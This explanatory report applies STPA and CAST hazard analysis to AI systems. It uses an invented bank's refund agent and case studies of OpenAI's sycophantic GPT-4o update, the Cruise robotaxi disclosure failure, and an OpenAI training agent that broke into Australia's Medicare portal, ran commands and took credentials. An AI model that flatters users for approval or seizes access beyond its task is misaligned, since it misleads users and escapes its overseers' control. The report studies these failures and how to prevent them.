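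Signposts won't reveal gradual drift, so the bank also needs leading indicators, which are measurements that give a warning before a loss occurs. Carlucci and colleagues recommend several for AI developers, including how much activity the monitoring covers, how long staff take to intervene after an alert, and how many exceptions to the agent's restrictions are in force. The bank's versions might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

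| Assumption | Indicator | How often | Action if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security can stop all payments within five minutes | Refunds that leave during a drill after security withdraws access | Monthly | Keep the agent off until security finds the remaining route |
| Monitoring detects the phone-call trick | Share of planted false claims that raise an alarm | Weekly | Send all claims that mention a call to staff |
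| Staff have time to check claims properly | Claims per clerk each day, and errors in a sample that a second clerk checks again | Weekly | Lower the number of claims the service accepts through the agent |
| Temporary permissions really are temporary | Number and age of exceptions | Weekly | Remove any exception older than 30 days |
| Units accept handovers promptly | Share accepted within 15 minutes | Monthly | Review who is on call |

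The planted claims show whether a quiet alarm still works.

The action belongs in the table because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their other goals. Leveson and Thomas therefore advise organisations to agree on the response beforehand and suggest an independent group may need to watch the indicators. Internal audit could do this at the bank. If it found a 40-day-old permission that let two product engineers restore refunds, it would report the permission to security, which would have to remove it that day even if product still found it convenient.

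## Analysing AI incidents after the event

Organisations discover some control gaps only after the gaps have caused harm. Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST) is for those cases. It uses the same concepts as STPA, but the analyst starts from an incident and works out why the controls didn't prevent it.

### The CAST procedure

Leveson set out the procedure in a 2019 handbook. The analyst first lists the facts without judging them: the loss, the hazard behind it, the safety constraint that nobody enforced, and the events in order. At the invented bank, the list would include "Product restored refunds at 9 a.m. on Thursday" but not "Product failed to check with security", which assigns blame before anyone has asked whether the product team knew there was something to check. The analyst should instead use each event to raise questions, such as what the engineer could see on the screen at 9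 a.m.

The analyst then draws the control structure as it was on the day, even if the bank has changed its policies or permissions since.

Next, the analyst records, for each controller, what it was responsible for, what it did or did not do, what it believed, and why its action seemed right at the time. Leveson assumes that most people come to work intending to do a good job, so explanations such as "the engineer was careless" or "the committee used poor judgement" are incomplete.

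The analyst also examines the structure as a whole, including communication and coordination, safety culture, financial pressure, and changes in the months or years before the incident. Finally, the analyst writes recommendations, gives each one an owner, and arranges for someone to check later whether they worked.

### Knowing how it ended

The main difficulty is hindsight bias, because the analyst already knows the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those he told which outcome had supposedly occurred rated it as more likely than those he didn't tell, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

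An analyst can limit hindsight bias by recording when each piece of information reached each controller, including information that was reassuring. The analyst can also check how often the same warning had previously been a false alarm. If the security team's alarm had gone off falsely every night for a month, ignoring it the next night looks more understandable.

The three cases below rely on public accounts, most of them by organisations explaining their own mistakes. In the tables of what each unit knew, "inferred" marks anything that goes beyond those accounts.

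### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how the update got through its checks.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Tests and a user trial go well, some expert testers have doubts, and OpenAI decides to launch |
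| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout and finishes it the next day |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its account |

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. The results of offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

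| Unit | What it knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff running offline tests | Scores were generally good | Report the scores |
| Staff running the A/B test | Users who tried the model liked it | Report the results |
| Expert testers | Something seemed slightly off | Raise a concern, but not block the launch (inferred) |
| Researchers studying emotional reliance | How users can come to depend on a model (inferred) | Little, because their work was not yet part of the launch process (inferred) |
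| Whoever decided to launch | The good results and the testers' doubts | Launch or hold back |

OpenAI writes that "we" weighed the evidence and chose to launch because of positive signals from users, but it doesn't identify the person or unit that decided. A CAST analyst inside the company would want to know that first.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training as a new reward. A model trained to please users would naturally do well on such a test. This explanation is an inference, but OpenAI does say that the A/B test lacked the right signals to detect the problem. The bank's product team made a similar mistake with its satisfaction scores.

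OpenAI had tested several improvements separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This record best fits an authority mismatch. The testers' job was to catch what the automated tests missed, but OpenAI had no rule about what should happen if they did, and no agreement on how much weight to give doubts that nobody could quantify. The testers' doubts did reach the people deciding, so better communication between them would have changed little.

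OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call", but at the time it had to weigh two sets of good results against testers' vague unease. How reasonable it was to discount that unease depends on how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates, which the account doesn't include. OpenAI had released five major updates since the previous May. Discounting the testers' concern was understandable if they had complained about all five and nothing had gone wrong, but much less so if this was their first complaint. Someone with access to the testers' notes could probably find out in a day.

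A weak model is a poor explanation, since OpenAI solved the immediate problem by going back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out, because it could explain why OpenAI gave users' approval so much weight. OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor, but a company has little reason to mention them in an apology.

OpenAI's understanding of its users had also gone out of date. It writes that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. By then, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Flattery does more harm to people seeking personal advice, such as whether to stop taking their medication, than to people writing a birthday poem.

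A better-designed launch process would plausibly have prevented this. A sycophancy test that could block a launch might have been enough, and OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to the process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems based on testers' impressions alone, even when A/B tests look good. This promise matters more for the next problem, which may be one nobody has written a test for, though it will also delay some good updates.

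### The Cruise robotaxi crash

The launch decision at OpenAI went wrong even though the warning reached the people deciding. In an earlier case, at the robotaxi company Cruise, information spread throughout the company but did not get outside it. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the boards of Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and published its report in January 2024.

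| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 9.29 p.m. | A human driver hits a pedestrian and throws her into the path of a Cruise car, which hits her, stops, then pulls over, dragging her about 20 feet |
| 3 October | Cruise staff play a video of the crash to city, state and federal officials, but do not tell them about the dragging |
| 3 October | Cruise sends a written report to the federal road safety regulator that omits the dragging |
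| 13 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) receives footage of the dragging, having heard about it from another agency |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. They included engineers, lawyers, senior leaders, and communications and government affairs staff.

| Unit | What it knew on 3 October | What it could do |
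|---|---|---|
| Engineering | The car had dragged the pedestrian | Supply the video and explain it |
| Legal and government affairs | The same | Tell regulators, aloud or in writing |
| Senior leadership | The same | Order full disclosure |
| Regulators | Only what they saw and heard; the DMV said its footage ended when the car first stopped | Ask questions; suspend permits |

Cruise planned to rely on the video to show officials what had happened. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. In CAST terms, this looks like a failed handover. Cruise's staff believed they had passed on the information by playing the video, and they didn't check that officials had received it. Nobody seems to have had the job of saying that the car had dragged the pedestrian, though this is an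 inference.

This explanation is too kind to Cruise by itself, because a dropped video call can't account for the false report that Cruise later admitted submitting. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting media reports that blamed their car for the original collision. The firm also listed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive, but Cruise and General Motors were paying for the investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted the false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

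The car's software accounts for a different part of the harm. It misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. A better system might not have dragged the pedestrian, but it would not have changed what people told the regulators the next morning.

Giving officials a written description of the video and requiring them to confirm that they had seen all of it would probably have cleared up the DMV's misunderstanding within a day. It probably wouldn't have done much more, because the report to the federal regulator was already in writing and Cruise left the dragging out of that too. An interface can help people who want to pass information on, but at least some of the problem here seems to have been that people at Cruise didn't want to enough.

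### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, so it got into non-public parts of the service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

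Most of the later dates come from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these messages in order. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, supplies two of the dates.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaches the portal, run by the agency Services Australia |
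| July | OpenAI starts reviewing old training runs after learning that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology company |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
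| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have been informed |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| By 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

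Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. The two dates agree, because it was still the 18th in the United States.

| Unit | What it knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff running the training | The task, but not the breach until the review (inferred) | Restrict the agent's internet access; monitor it |
| OpenAI's security team | The breach, by 12 August | Notify Australia, perhaps after others approved (inferred) |
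| Services Australia's security team | Nothing until 11 September, then a report of a "security vulnerability" | Fix the portal; alert other agencies; call OpenAI |
| The prime minister's office | Nothing until about 19 September | Coordinate the response; tell the public |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, which is an ordinary and fairly respectable reason. OpenAI was also working through billions of runs, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, so Services Australia may have been one of many cases waiting to be handled. It isn't public whether it was, or who decided that it could wait.

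After four weeks of checking, though, OpenAI still got an important detail wrong in its notice. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but OpenAI's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early message marked "incomplete" would have served Services Australia better. Kwon now agrees that it is better to inform people with partial information.

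On the Australian side, each person who handled the email seems to have acted sensibly. The security staff received what looked like a tip about a weakness, so they checked whether the weakness was real. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's later *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify incidents like this one. Because people were unsure how new the incident was, nobody considered its wider implications early on. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that an earlier audit found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency accepted the auditors' ten recommendations, but it would take more evidence to connect those weaknesses to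 this delay.

The record supports two late handovers, one between OpenAI and Australia and a shorter one within the Australian government. How the breach happened is a separate question, and it was disputed early on. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's own archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login, so the agent might only have gone where the website directed it. That could explain how it read some files, but it does not easily explain how the agent ran commands and retrieved credentials, both of which OpenAI acknowledged a few days later. Neither side had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote, so the exact technique remains uncertain. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the portal was vulnerable, which means that someone with worse intentions might have found the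 same way in for nearly three months.

Poor judgement about when to notify is a fair description, and Kwon more or less accepts it. Commercial pressure is also possible. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman didn't mention the breach. Nothing public shows whether Altman knew about it by then, and an analyst would have to establish that before drawing any conclusion, though a reader who knows the outcome will probably find his silence damning. Weakness in the model is the least convincing explanation, since the model was capable enough to get in.

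Dividing the delay into stages shows how much a better interface could have helped. The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 83 of those days to email the Australian government, which took the other nine to pass the news along. If OpenAI had phoned the right official and that official had told everyone at once, the office would have heard at most nine days sooner. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved at least 26 more days, since OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. Only better monitoring could have shortened the remaining delay of up to 54 days, before OpenAI noticed the breach. None of these changes would have prevented the agent's breach in June. OpenAI would have had to restrict what an experimental model could reach, and it has since added network restrictions and more monitoring.

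Australia has not yet created such a duty. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the government accepted all of the review's recommendations in November, but the one on reporting asks it only to consider mandatory deadlines. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, as saying the company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". This suggests that a deadline of a few days is practical, although such a claim is easier to make about another company's incident.

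Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. If the law punished companies heavily for what they found in their old training runs, they would have a reason to stop looking. A penalty for late reporting would give them less reason to stop, provided it also covered companies that could have looked but chose not to.

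## Judging whether an analysis is good enough

To decide whether STPA is worth the effort, the bank needs to know whether analysts who use it find dangers that other methods miss. It also needs a way to tell a good analysis from a bad one, because a long table of unsafe control actions looks thorough even if the analysts didn't know about the agent's second account.

### Tests against other methods

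The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, compared how comprehensive, practical and cost-effective several methods were for analysing hazards in digital control systems, including fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and STPA. EPRI concluded that no single method was adequate for digital systems. STPA's supporters nevertheless often cite the study as a blind comparison that STPA won, meaning that the analysts didn't know what had already gone wrong with the system. Sandia National Laboratories later developed a process that combines STPA with fault trees.

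*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a later evaluation, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose design is easier to judge. Specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed using standard methods. The specialists saw records of what had gone wrong in service only after finishing their analyses.

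One of the systems was software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) reports that the project found three flaws that could make such software shut down both engines. One of them could do so without any failure, through an interaction between three systems when a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. Records then showed that software of this kind had shut down both engines on aircraft in 2016 and 2018, because of flaws that exactly matched the STPA findings. After the 2018 event, the aircraft was stuck on the runway, and maintenance staff couldn't locate the problem because no component had failed.

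This is the best evidence here that STPA can find real flaws that standard methods missed, since the specialists could not have worked backwards from the events. It doesn't show how much of the result was due to STPA, because no similar group re-examined the same software with another method. The two matches also don't show how many of the other findings were false alarms. Thomas helped develop STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA.

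The specialists viewed STPA very favourably. All of them thought it could identify interactions that current methods can overlook, and 87% thought it should be part of safety assessment. They were less sure about the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation contributed to two fatal crashes. Of the group, 69% said STPA would catch the aircraft's problems more reliably than current practice, and 25% gave no answer. The percentages are all consistent with a group of 16, in which one person's answer changes a result by about six percentage points.

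Both comparisons were about machines and their operators. The closest evidence for interdependent departments is still the military coordination studies, which didn't separate the effect of the coordination steps from the effect of ordinary STPA.

### Google's experience

Google's case is closer to the bank's, because its engineers apply STPA to software that many teams share, and have done so since 2020. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites Google's account of a pilot in which two engineers worked part time for five months. Google judged that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

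That is an impressive result, but Google was judging its own project, and the incidents had already happened. People who know how an outage began will easily recognise its cause in a list of defects. Mylius doesn't name the four incidents, so readers can't check how closely the defects matched them.

Google described one outage in more detail in a 2024 article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals. A program at Google reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 it received far too low a figure for one critical service and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The cut was due to take effect several weeks later, so that someone had time to step in, but nobody was told about it. The quota fell and caused a significant outage. The bank's 90-minute hold on refunds would be just as useless if no one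 looked for fraud during that time.

In a later case, Google's engineers found a flaw before it caused an incident. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a planned system for publishing road closures on Google Maps. It would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and send only the differences. If one closure failed to reach the map, the next comparison would show no difference, so the system would never resend it. Drivers would go down a closed road even though every component worked as designed. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaw after launch would have taken months.

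Their teaching material also includes a control gap that the bank would recognise. Two teams are both responsible for responding to alerts, and neither restores the previous version of a faulty service because each expects the other to do it.

These accounts come from people who promote STPA inside Google. An ordinary design review lasting 26 hours might also have found the road-closure flaw. Still, the example is specific enough for any software engineer to follow the reasoning and see that the flaw was real.

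### Applications to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) reports one of the early tests on AI. It covers three very different systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists monthly for eight months. For the image generators, the researchers held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

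They concluded that STPA's main steps apply to AI but need adapting, because some models are opaque or produce complex outputs. One benefit they report is a traceable chain from each harm to the people who could reduce it. These findings rest on their own experience of using the method, which shows that STPA is workable for AI but not that it is better than other methods.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) provide prompts that help an analyst think of ways a controller could lose control of a process when the controller or the process contains AI. They deliberately kept to a simple control loop, and they list systems with several AI agents or no single controller among the cases they have not fully addressed. A bank therefore couldn't cite this study as evidence that STPA finds gaps between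 units.

Other analyses have covered more than one unit. Mylius analysed an AI agent working inside an AI company, included several teams among the controllers, and found both organisational and technical causes. In *STPA for program management*, Ram and Holthaus (2025) applied STPA to a Google programme that selects training material about generative AI for the company's divisions.

| Study | What the analysts modelled | Several organisational units? |
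|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | How people develop and use three AI systems | Partly; the cases were chosen to vary the type of AI |
| Mylius | An AI agent inside an AI company | Yes |
| Ram and Holthaus | A training programme about AI | Yes: leaders, a central team and divisional representatives |
| Barrett and colleagues | A controller and the process it controls | No, a single loop |
| Carlucci and colleagues | A generic AI developer, from public documents | Yes |

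Analysts can draw several units in one control structure, but that doesn't show that companies that do so have fewer incidents. Finding out would take years of incident records from companies that use STPA and from similar companies that don't.

### What an analysis costs

Reported costs vary widely, partly because people count different things.

| Analysis | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part time for five months |
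| Google's later analyses of complex systems | Engineer-weeks each |
| Road closures on Google Maps | 26 engineer-hours |
| Google's AI training programme | About 50 hours in total |
| An AI-controlled "loyal wingman" aircraft, using STPA-Coordination | 54 hours to build the analysis in modelling software |

The training programme is the closest match for the bank because it crossed several units. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 hours of their combined time. If analysing the refund agent took as long, at an illustrative £100 an hour, it would cost £5,000, or about two days of false refunds at £2,400 a day. The bank would also have to pay for the fixes and for keeping the analysis up to date.

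Expertise may be harder to find than time. Holthaus recalls in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. An earlier class focused on drawing control structures, and people struggled to choose the right level of detail in two days.

An audit of a US government project shows what can happen without that expertise. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) examined a multi-year STPA of an important information system that had disappointed its sponsors. They scored it on 70 items from the 2025 SAE standard, from 0 for "not addressed" to 3 for "fully addressed". Of these, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3, and two did not apply. The engineers were talented and used the right vocabulary,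 but had not done most of the work those terms refer to.

The scores are a little harsh, because SAE had not published the standard when the project started. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviewing the work. They may be right, but both helped develop STPA or its security version, and they recommend more STPA training and expert help. If we blame every disappointing result on bad execution, no result can count against the method. A method that talented engineers can get this wrong over several years also has a real drawback, whoever is to blame.

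### Drafting with language models

Language models can do some of the tedious work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each blank with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip a question as a tired analyst might. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

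The researchers also had the tool analyse itself, then checked how many of 29 safety principles for such tools appeared in the result. A pair of strong models recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. Better models evidently help, but the test was easier than finding an unknown danger because the researchers were looking for principles they had already written down. An apparent early jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

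Tetteh and colleagues list several ways such tools go wrong. A model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". If nobody records the prompt and the model version, a reviewer can't trace where an entry came from. Someone could also steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

For control gaps, the bigger problem is the description the model works from. If the bank's documents don't mention the agent's second account, the model has no basis for inferring that it exists. The documents also don't show what people in each unit wrongly believe. The bank could reasonably use a model to draft answers to the 68 questions about the refund agent's control actions and suggest scenarios that people missed, but staff would still have to check the permissions, interview each unit and run the drills.

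### Objections to the method

Two analysts given the same system will probably produce different lists. NASA's *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024) calls hazard analysis "a guided human enumeration", and people guided by the same questions can still think of different answers. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best option for new AI systems, because there is little data to use instead. STPA also traces each finding to a loss, so other people can at least see where they disagree.

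Some of the disagreement may be only in the wording. When Tetteh and colleagues first compared analyses by different models, their tool reported complete disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. After they switched to counting shared words, the tool still missed many matches. Comparing meanings raised the match rates by 43 to 61 percentage points.

Real differences can help a bank estimate how many loss scenarios it has missed. Suppose two teams work separately on the refund agent. One finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 50, with 25 in common. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all scenarios, the total would be 50 ÷ 0.625, or 80. Together the teams have found 65, so about 15 remain. The true number of missed scenarios is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the same well-hidden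 problems.

One objection is that nobody can show an analysis is complete. Analysts can work through all four types of unsafe action and still give poor answers or overlook a controller missing from the diagram. But as Mylius argues, a systematic method has the advantage that its coverage is easier to check than that of a brainstorming session. The bank should treat a finished table as proof only that analysts asked the questions, and keep the cap on payments in case they got an answer wrong.

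STPA produces no probabilities, so managers may object that they can't tell which of 80 scenarios to deal with first. They can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss, but a severe loss that is almost impossible may then rank above a moderate one that happens weekly. Where the bank has good records, such as how often the payment system goes down or how often clerks misread a claim, it should use them, which is a sensible reason to combine STPA with fault trees. No such records exist for the chance that three units will each leave a new kind of fraud to the others, and an invented percentage would only make the ranking look more exact than it is.

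An analysis may also describe procedures that staff don't follow in practice. Erik Hollnagel, who created FRAM, has argued for "Safety-II", in which organisations learn from how everyday work succeeds as well as from what goes wrong. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that the older approach he contrasts with this bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Even if Leveson is right about the history, an analyst at the bank could still fill in a control structure from policies alone. STPA allows better evidence but doesn't require it, so a reviewer has to ask what evidence supports each arrow.

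The hardest objection to this use of STPA is that departments have their own interests. Analysts can record conflicting targets as a cause, but they have more trouble when a unit has a reason to mislead them. The product team might not mention the second account in an interview because security would make the team close it, and each unit might describe its duties narrowly so that the gap appears to be another unit's responsibility.

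A control structure built mostly from interviews will contain those distortions. The analyst can reduce them by relying on permissions and payment records where possible, and by letting each unit correct what the others have said about it. But if senior management wants the refund service to stay fast and doesn't much care about the fraud, a better diagram won't change that. The analysis can show the choice between speed and preventing fraud, but someone with authority still has to make it.

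### A reviewer's checklist

Someone outside the three units, such as an internal auditor, should judge the analysis of the refund agent before the bank relies on it. The reviewer should ask for evidence on each item and not combine the items into a score, because one missing account can matter more than many well-presented tables.

Checking every entry would take too long, so the reviewer can pick ten at random and trace each one back to its source. If a fifth of all entries were faulty, a sample of ten would include at least one faulty entry about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10).

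| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Did someone with authority over every unit commission the work? | An instruction from the chief operating officer that covers all three units, and a list of any losses left out, with reasons |
| Did the lead analyst know how to do STPA? | Earlier analyses they led, and notes from reviews held during this one |
| Does the control structure match the running service? | Current permissions and accounts, and a drill in which payments stop when security withdraws access |
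| Does each safety constraint have an owner who can enforce it? | A demonstration by the owner, including the information that would prompt them to act |
| Did analysts consider every control action? | Answers to all 68 questions, with a reason wherever one does not apply |
| Did they consider the units together? | Tables of combinations and their order, including the case in which no unit acts |
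| Do the scenarios explain people's mistakes? | Notes from separate interviews, and the origin of each false belief |
| Did they consider attackers? | Deliberate causes in the scenarios, and comments from someone who tests AI agents for weaknesses |
| Did people check anything a language model drafted? | The prompts and model version, and the name of the person who checked each entry against the bank's own records |
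| How much might the analysts have missed? | A second team's separate list, matched by meaning, and an estimate of what both teams missed |
| Can the bank respond before the harm exceeds its limit? | Timings from an unannounced drill, from the first false refund to the last payment |
| Do the fixes work? | Results of tests in which someone tried to break each rule |
| Will anyone notice when the analysis goes out of date? | A named person for each assumption, and a record of the last change that made them reopen the analysis |
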